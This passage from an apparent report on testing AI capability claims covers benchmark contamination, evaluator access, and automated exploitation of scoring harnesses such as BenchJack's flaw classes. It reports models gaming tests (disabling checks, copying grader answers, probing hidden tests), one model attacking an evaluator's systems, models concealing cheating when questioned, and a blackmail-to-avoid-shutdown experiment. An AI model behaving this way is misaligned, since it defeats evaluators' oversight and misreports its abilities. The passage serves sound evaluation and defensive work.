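Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error, which averages out to zero and doesn't depend on ability. If this is right, more questions bring the average closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson find the assumption fairly reasonable for people but not for AI models, whose results also shift in systematic ways. Their fuller version for a single question is:

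φ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> + s(x<sub>i</sub>) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε<sub>i</sub>

The added terms are the effects of the question's wording (s), settings such as how random the output is (r), and context such as the instructions given to the model (g). Asking more questions does not average out the last two. ARC Prize could have run Astra on ten times as many games with the standard harness and still not known that it would score 99.9% with the other harness. The wording term causes a similar problem because benchmark designers normally write each question in only one way.

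Other theories lead to different interpretations of the same answers. Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates, so two AI models with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Cognitive diagnostic models break ability into separate skills, such as the addition and subtraction needed to work out 3 + 4 − 1. They include a "slip" probability, the chance of failing a question despite having the skills, and a "guess" probability, the chance of answering correctly without them, through luck or a shortcut. A destructive tester is in effect testing whether the guess probability is high.

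Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is correct, and they offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators can record and justify the assumptions they chose. Similarly, in a validity framework from researchers at Stanford, evaluators decide whether a score on a mathematics benchmark is meant to show that a model can pass mathematics tests or that it can reason more broadly, since the broader claim needs more kinds of evidence. For Astra, the narrow claim is "plays games like these well" and the broad one is "learns unfamiliar things quickly". Testers who don't know which claim they are testing can't tell whether a failure on, say, a card game counts against it.

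### Rival explanations and what they predict

The evaluator then lists the rival explanations for the score and, for each, a result that the explanation predicts but the claim rules out. The table gives these explanations and results for the claim that the 99.9% score supports.

| Rival explanation | Result that it predicts and the claim forbids | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score drops sharply on new games that people find equally hard | New games, or a search of the training data |
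| Shortcut | The model fails once testers remove a cue, such as a colour that always marks the goal, without changing the rules | Permission to alter the games |
| Faulty scorer | The recorded moves do not complete the levels when someone replays them in a clean copy of the game | The harness code and the logs of moves |
| Human help | The score drops when outsiders run the model with only the stated instructions | Every prompt and transcript |
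| Selection of the best runs | Fresh runs at the same setting, all of them counted, fall well short of the headline | A record of every run, or money to repeat them |

The colour cue is invented, and testers would have to look for real ones. Some checks need no new experiment. ARC Prize published Astra's scores at all six effort settings, so readers can check how much picking the best setting could have raised the reported score. With the Provider Adapter, the scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, so it added at most 3.2 points. On the standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7% and don't always rise with effort. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% on "low". A reader who took 62.7% as typical of Astra on that harness would badly overestimate its performance.

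The Next Web reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have swapped one setting's score for a better one. OpenAI also changed five other figures after publication. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI is more forgiving, because configurations and grading often change in the hours before a launch, but he wants companies to say what they changed. A complete record of the runs would let outsiders determine which view fits a given score.

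Transcripts are useful for a similar reason. ARC Prize staff read 160 replays and reasoning traces from two earlier models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI says that analysis prompted it to read Sol's attempts, which is how it noticed what the harness was discarding. Astra's notes track object positions, the rules and its unfinished plans. They are some evidence that it had not memorised solutions, although a model could also write sensible notes about a game it had seen before.

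### Human help: the enzyme dispute

Human help can be hard to rule out because it can reach a model long before the test begins. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found an unusual molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a "Claude-led discovery" that might be a new way to edit genes.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* gives Anthropic's account of the discovery. The company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were later cut to the 20 most compelling. One agent then spotted a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene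 for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern was similar to that of the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic described its scientists' part as "only high-level direction".

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but had not published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later versions. Anthropic regards an array of RNA molecules and a protein associated with the enzyme as Claude's key contribution, but Mestre says his group had found them more than a year earlier.

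Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself.

Both accounts could be true, since separate groups sometimes find the same thing. If Mestre can document his earlier work, that would disprove the claim that nobody had found the system before, but not the claim that Claude found it without being told, which needs separate tests. An evaluator could ask the version of Claude that did the search to describe the system without access to the database. If it succeeded, the information must have been in its training, and according to Anthropic, no published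 paper could have supplied it.

The evaluator could also repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings. If that version found the system too, the discovery could be explained without a leak. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model is also a weaker one. An outsider would also want to know how much people helped Claude, including who cut 3,500 enzymes to 20 and on what grounds. The Irish Times says that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts. Only Anthropic can supply most of what these tests require.

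### Deciding beforehand what would count as a break

Testers should write down what would break the claim before they see any results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of a model's dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Developers who follow it state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They also state what evidence would have changed the report's conclusions, which the standard calls "falsification" conditions, and disclose whether anyone registered those conditions in advance. The standard also covers the number of runs, the average or best score, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

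If no possible score would have changed the developer's conclusion, the evaluation was what Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test". STREAM makes this flaw visible but can't prevent it. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer could comply while setting a threshold that no model would reach.

For Astra, the parties might agree on 40 new games that human testers find as hard as the old ones, with five runs at high effort on the Provider Adapter and every run counted. They could decide that an average below 90% breaks the claim, and that a crashed run counts for neither side until someone has found the cause. These numbers are only an illustration, but it matters that neither side can change the agreed numbers after seeing the scores.

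Sometimes nobody can defend a particular threshold, and the evaluator can use a comparison instead. Coston's 2026 procedure does this to test whether an algorithm predicts something it shouldn't. In her university admissions example, the evaluator measures how far the algorithm's predictions miss each permissible outcome, such as grades or employment after graduation, and how far they miss an impermissible one, such as race. The evaluator recalibrates the predictions for each outcome before comparing the errors, so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the result. The algorithm passes only if its error is reliably larger for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one. It passed for gender but not for race. Coston also applies the procedure to criminal justice data to show its limits, and she advises combining it with other checks.

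The procedure works on algorithms that give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator can't apply it directly to a language model's benchmark score but can borrow the idea. If a model's success on each question depends at least as much on whether the answer was online as on how hard people find the question, contamination is a serious possibility. The evaluator can reach this conclusion without deciding how high a score must be to be suspicious.

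Criteria set in advance also restrain testers who hope for a failure. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many evaluations of "scheming" (AI models secretly working against people's wishes) because they "lack hypotheses and control conditions". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses this criticism alongside an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had tried repeatedly to produce blackmail. The result disproves the claim that the model would never attempt blackmail, but it is not evidence of how often the model does so in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conditions to make it happen.

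### Who runs the tests

The claimant should not be the only tester, for the reason Myers gave, but an outsider can have a stake too. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. It has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. A developer could still withdraw access. Even so, METR (2026) wrote in May that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. Readers have some reason to believe an evaluator's favorable findings about a company if it has also published criticism of that company.

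Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They are right to worry more about other business than about the evaluation fee, because a firm that runs a joint business with the company it assesses could lose much more than the fee by annoying its partner.

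Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first, on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to publicly without revealing what they cover.

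Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and this is the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. A favourable review from that tier deserves less weight than the same review from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

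OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promises them "deep access", and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they may use resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo has six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed.

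These assessors mostly examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch it, not whether an advertised score is genuine. But the terms they negotiate will probably influence what testers of capability claims can ask for.

### How much the tester should see

Developers have a reasonable case for limiting evaluators' access. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also reports concerns that some information would help malicious people and that details of training and computing power are trade secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

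The information a company most wants to protect can also be what evaluators need to judge a risk. METR therefore asks for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's terms with OpenAI provide some of this. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

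Employees also have to be willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, an evaluator who asks staff whether someone fed a model hints may now get fewer answers.

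For capability claims, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Testing the five rival explanations doesn't require seeing a model's architecture, so a developer can keep that secret without weakening the test much. But without the training data, the tester may be unable to settle a suspicion of contamination. The developer's staff could search the data for passages the tester picks, while the tester watches. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for hazardous details, in which the developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent third party, and publishes that party's statement. The tester should always get the transcripts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so developers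 can evidently accept sharing them.

Budget also limits what a tester can examine. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Small teams can still find vulnerabilities. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new ones. But if a team that size reports finding nothing, readers need to know how much it had time to try.

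Testing a single capability claim takes fewer people, but it can still be expensive. ARC Prize reported that Astra's best run cost $18,817. At that price, five repeats would cost about $94,000, not including the cost of writing new games. If the agreement doesn't settle who pays for the repeats, the testers will probably do only one run and won't be able to tell whether its score was typical or lucky.

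## Testing whether the score can be had without the capability

Testers can save much of that money by attacking the measurement before they attack the model. If a program that does none of the work can score 90%, a model's 90% is no evidence of capability, and five repeats of the run would only reproduce the fault. The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Run null and random agents through the harness and record what they score.
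2. List everything the tested agent can read or alter while it works.
3. Check whether the answers are among those things, or online.
4. Have people check a sample of the tasks and reference answers by hand.
5. Read the transcripts of successful runs.
6. Correct the faults and work out the score again.

### Programs that do no work

A null agent can be a few lines of code. It might submit nothing, or hand back the starting files unchanged. A random agent picks blindly among the available answers or actions. On a multiple-choice test with four options it will get about 25%, so an evaluator should take that much away from everybody's score:

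adjusted score = (observed score − null score) / (maximum score − null score)

A model that answers 70% of such questions correctly has an adjusted score of 60%.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. Before accepting a task, they confirm that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the baseline they expect. They then report (r − b)/(c − b), where r is the agent's raw result, b is the baseline and c is an estimate of the best attainable result. Results below the baseline count as zero. An agent that returns the starting aircraft design unchanged therefore scores 0%, even if that design can already fly.

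A null agent's score of zero doesn't show that the harness can't be exploited, though. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with tests that fail on the unrepaired code, so an agent that changes nothing should score zero. Researchers at Berkeley still got a near-perfect score with a program that repairs nothing. Their program exploited the way the harness produces the score, which a null agent does only by accident.

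### What the agent can reach

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, the automated auditor that wrote this program, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They began with past incidents in which AI agents got high scores without doing the task, and sorted the causes into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the scorer, so its changes can affect the score |
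| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference solution, on the machine or online |
| Agent's code in the scorer | The scorer runs code or data that the agent controls |
| AI judge open to influence | A language model grades the work, and text in the work can sway the grade |
| Loose text matching | The scorer looks for expected words, which a wrong answer can also contain |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The checks test something easier than the task |
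| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts signals, such as test results, that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, such as control of the whole machine |

BenchJack takes a coding agent through three stages. First, the agent sets up the benchmark and traces each point at which the scorer reads something a tested model could have written. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw, using ordinary code-analysis tools. Finally, it writes a program meant to get the highest score without solving anything, runs it, and improves it. The program must start the benchmark in the official way, with a default or minimal agent, and may use only the information and actions available to a tested model. Without these rules, the program might show only that a dishonest operator can fake a score.

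In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported BenchJack's results on ten popular benchmarks, which contain about 8,600 tasks in programming, web browsing, desktop computing and similar work. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each benchmark and a near-perfect score on nine, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one method to work on all of them.

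BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws across the eight classes. This count is weaker evidence than the scores, because a score proves that the exploit works, while some of the flaws could not raise a score on their own. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. An evaluator with little time should examine how the harness separates the agent from the scorer before looking at individual tasks, because one flaw in that separation can compromise every task.

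The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack on them again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, were still highly exploitable. The benchmarks that held up better had strong isolation, scored deterministically and read results in a fixed format. For the four best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of repair and attack reduced the exploitable share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld.

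Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a different attacker might. The AI developer Poolside describes a similar experience in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Its agent had been finding reference solutions in the project histories left in the task files. Staff removed the histories, reviewed more samples and found several deeper layers of exploits. They concluded that patching the benchmark alone could not stop the deepest ones.

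Developers can also have access to a benchmark's answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, and has exclusive access to a subset of them. This does not prove that OpenAI trained a model on those problems. An evaluator could still ask for an OpenAI model's separate scores on that subset and on the rest, and should use new problems if they still suspect contamination.

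### Faulty tasks

A secure harness still gives wrong scores if the tasks or the reference answers are wrong. Reviewers can rarely check every task in depth, so the faults they find depend on how they choose which tasks to check.

At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details missing from the description. One test required a function with a particular name, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the fault described. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults together, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

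Both kinds of fault lower scores, as expected, because the audit covered problems that a model often failed. Wang and colleagues wrongly cite it as evidence of tests that incorrect solutions could pass, a fault that would raise scores. To find faults of that kind, an evaluator has to look at tasks that models pass.

The later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found faults in both directions. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and their count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

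Most of these faults make a task unfairly hard, because the tests are too strict or the description is incomplete or misleading. But some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category and the engineers put 9.4%, their largest disagreement. Tests that check too little may be common elsewhere. In Cole and colleagues' software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check available to the agent but scored zero on the hidden cases.

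By the AI-assisted count, about 170 SWE-bench Pro tasks had a fault that works against an honest solver. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, since a broken task isn't necessarily impossible, or it may have copied the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

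Nearly impossible tasks are useful for detecting contamination. OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

FrontierMath had faults on a similar scale, even though expert mathematicians had vetted it. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a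 news aggregator's summary of Epoch's announcement.

On a small test, a single fault can visibly change the score. The hardest level of the original FrontierMath, Tier 4, had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grader fault discovered in January 2026 had denied GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for one problem. Another problem was misstated. Epoch gave the corrected version only to models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. This saved money, but only models already doing well could gain from the correction.

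Technical failures can lower a score too. When Epoch ran xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts hit connection errors and were generally marked incorrect. Grok 4's reported score was 2%.

### What tested models actually did

To learn whether a model benefited from a weakness in the test, an evaluator has to read the transcripts of the model's runs, which record each step it took. Evaluators often call it cheating when a model gets a score in a way the task was not meant to allow, though the word does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

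In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of the centre's past transcripts. An AI tool searched them for successful cheating, and people confirmed each case in the table.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
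| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), on exploiting known security weaknesses | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the weakness | 4.8% |

These percentages are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that the benchmarks may have involved different models and numbers of attempts, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even the 4.8% cheating rate would account for almost a quarter of a model's score on that benchmark if the score were 20%.

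In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute counted attempts to cheat, including those that failed. The evaluations were security tasks in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, under rules that limit what it may attack. An AI monitor read the transcripts, and staff estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had already identified. Every model tried to cheat in some runs.

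The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1% (67 of 475 runs)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

With 475 runs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate is about three points either way, so its lead over Sol is weak evidence of a real difference. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. Its staff also read transcripts by hand for every evaluation AISI publishes, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

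In the most alarming case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Reading transcripts is slow, and AISI tested two faster substitutes. When staff asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases.

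*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found written reasoning more helpful. Among 13 models, most of them older than AISI's, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. An evaluator can use such reasoning to find cheating quickly, but a run without it may still involve cheating, so the commands are better evidence.

The people who submit an agent to a public leaderboard can cheat as well. Terminal-Bench lists several cases on its own leaderboard. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent came with copies of the tests, which the company calls an accident. ForgeCode's agent in several instances downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in its instruction file. Terminal-Bench removed the first two submissions and gave ForgeCode zero for the affected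 runs. It now requires transcripts for every passing run and has an AI judge review them.

That judge may still miss some of this. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out that some failures show up only when an auditor compares many transcripts. An agent with hidden answers could look just quick on any one task. If it went straight to the right solution on 80 unrelated tasks without trying a wrong one, an auditor with all 80 transcripts would have good reason to be suspicious.

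### Whether anyone used the weakness

A developer can fairly object that a model may not have exploited a benchmark that can be exploited. The evidence on SWE-bench Verified supports this. BenchJack, which was instructed to look for a way around the task, could get nearly full marks there without repairing anything. But the tested models were instructed to do the task, and CAISI's reviewers judged that only about 0.3% of their runs involved successful cheating.

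But a low rate for some models is little evidence about others. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying repairs from the projects' histories. Thaman offered all 13 models the same shortcuts, and the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but different later training, had a rate of only 0.6%. Models that almost never took a shortcut on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones.

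The best evidence is therefore the transcripts of the runs behind the claim. Even a small sample can reveal widespread cheating. If a quarter of a model's passes came from cheating, someone who could recognise a cheat and read 30 passing transcripts at random would almost certainly find one. If only 1% of passes came from cheating, the same reader would find nothing about three times in four.

Finding that a model cheated does not prove that it lacks the capability, so a tester can also fix the weakness and run the model again. In Thaman's experiment, simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing task success, so the models could evidently do much of the work without the shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from the grader's file. Once it could no longer reach that file, it solved the task without cheating.

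If the developer will neither release transcripts nor allow a repeat run, the claim stays unresolved. Terminal-Bench rightly requires submitters to supply transcripts, since they already have them. An outsider would have to pay for new runs, which might not reproduce what happened in the old ones.

### How to count the cheating

After finding the runs in which a model cheated, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision mattered more than anything else in the measurement. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. For example, Sol used its intermediate submissions in one task to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it recovered hidden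 source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; METR discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures assumes Sol could not do those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

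Whether the evaluator should count cheating as failure depends on the claim. If OpenAI claimed that Sol can do week-long tasks, cheating should count as failure, because Sol has not shown that it can do them honestly. If the claim were that Sol *cannot* do them, the same rule would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

METR had to make a judgement of this second kind about whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol could not, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible but much weaker than a measurement, and Sol may have cheated on the other benchmarks too. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

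Evaluators can set similar limits for an ordinary score. IQuest-Coder-V1's score is about 61% if every copied answer counts as a failure, and 81.4% if the model could have found all those repairs by itself. Only rerunning the test without the histories can narrow that range. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing such loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the task prompt. Clear rules also make results easier to interpret, because the wording of prompts and instructions can, METR believes, affect how often a model cheats.

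### Attacking a benchmark while building it

It is better to find these weaknesses before anyone has published a score. Cole and colleagues looked for them in OWE-Bench, which the expert-recruitment company Mercor released in November 2026. For each task, they instructed AI agents to get the highest score possible without doing the engineering. In some of these trials, the agents could read the scorer's source code. The scorer runs separately from the agent's workspace. It accepts only the files that the task asks for, and checks them with its own clean copy of the checking code and on hidden cases. Three people had to approve each task. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark.

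Fourteen models then each made eight attempts at every task, for a total of 2,912 attempts. AI reviewers read all of them, and people checked each exploit attempt that was counted. There were 38 exploit attempts, or 1.3% of the total. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of any model, at 5.3%.

None of the attempts to tamper with the scorer raised a score. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recover the hidden cases by guessing the numbers that had generated them. Argon wrote shortcuts for the functions it could see, but they failed the hidden checks. Eight attempts did earn some credit, mostly small amounts, and the researchers reduced those scores to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points and changed no rankings.

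The evidence that these scores did not come from cheating is much better than for most benchmarks, because the researchers examined every run and published the transcripts. The count of 38 may still be low, because people checked the exploits that the AI reviewers reported, and any that the reviewers missed would remain in the scores.

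## Testing whether the capability survives changed conditions

Even if the models earned their scores on OWE-Bench's 26 tasks without cheating, they might do much worse on a new task, because their skill may be narrower than the claim describes. For example, they might solve only problems similar to ones they have seen before. Kalaitzidis calls one form of this fault "context blindness". If a benchmark never varies its conditions, evaluators can't tell from its scores whether a competence is general or limited to the benchmark's own tasks.

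To separate them, a tester changes the conditions, within the scope of the claim, and compares the results.

| What the tester changes | Rival explanation | Result that breaks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The problems, for new ones of the same kind and difficulty | The model memorised the old problems | A success rate on the new problems reliably below the claimed rate |
| The wording, names or numbers, at the same difficulty | The model matches a familiar text | Right answers turn wrong much more often than wrong ones turn right |
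| A rule or a piece of evidence, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong | The model recalls the usual answer to problems that look like this one | The model keeps giving the old answer |
| The information that the task needs, by withholding it | The model gets the answer from other cues | Success well above chance, or a confident answer where none is possible |
| Each next case, in the light of the results so far | The fixed cases happen to miss the model's weak spots | A kind of task, within the claim's scope, on which the model reproducibly falls below the claimed rate |

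### New problems of the same kind

A model can't have memorised problems written after its training ended. The tester's difficulty is making the new problems exactly as hard as the old ones.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on new problems modelled on GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The new set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems by human writers who used no AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the drafts without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded about a third of the 2,108 drafts because the two answers differed. A tester who skipped this check would have counted many of those bad problems as model errors.

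The team also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models do worse with large numbers. Three checks suggest that the two sets were well matched. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

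Some newer models scored lower on the new problems than on the GSM8K benchmark. The largest drop was 8%, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests memorisation, although the relationship was moderate. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

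These results refute the claim that the weaker models solve such problems at their published rates, but not the claim that they can solve them at all. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, which it could not have seen. A steady score also doesn't prove that the training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers.

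New test problems may not stay unseen for long. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies that run the models. They held back some finished problems in case the rest leaked, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who plans to repeat the test.

### New wording and new numbers

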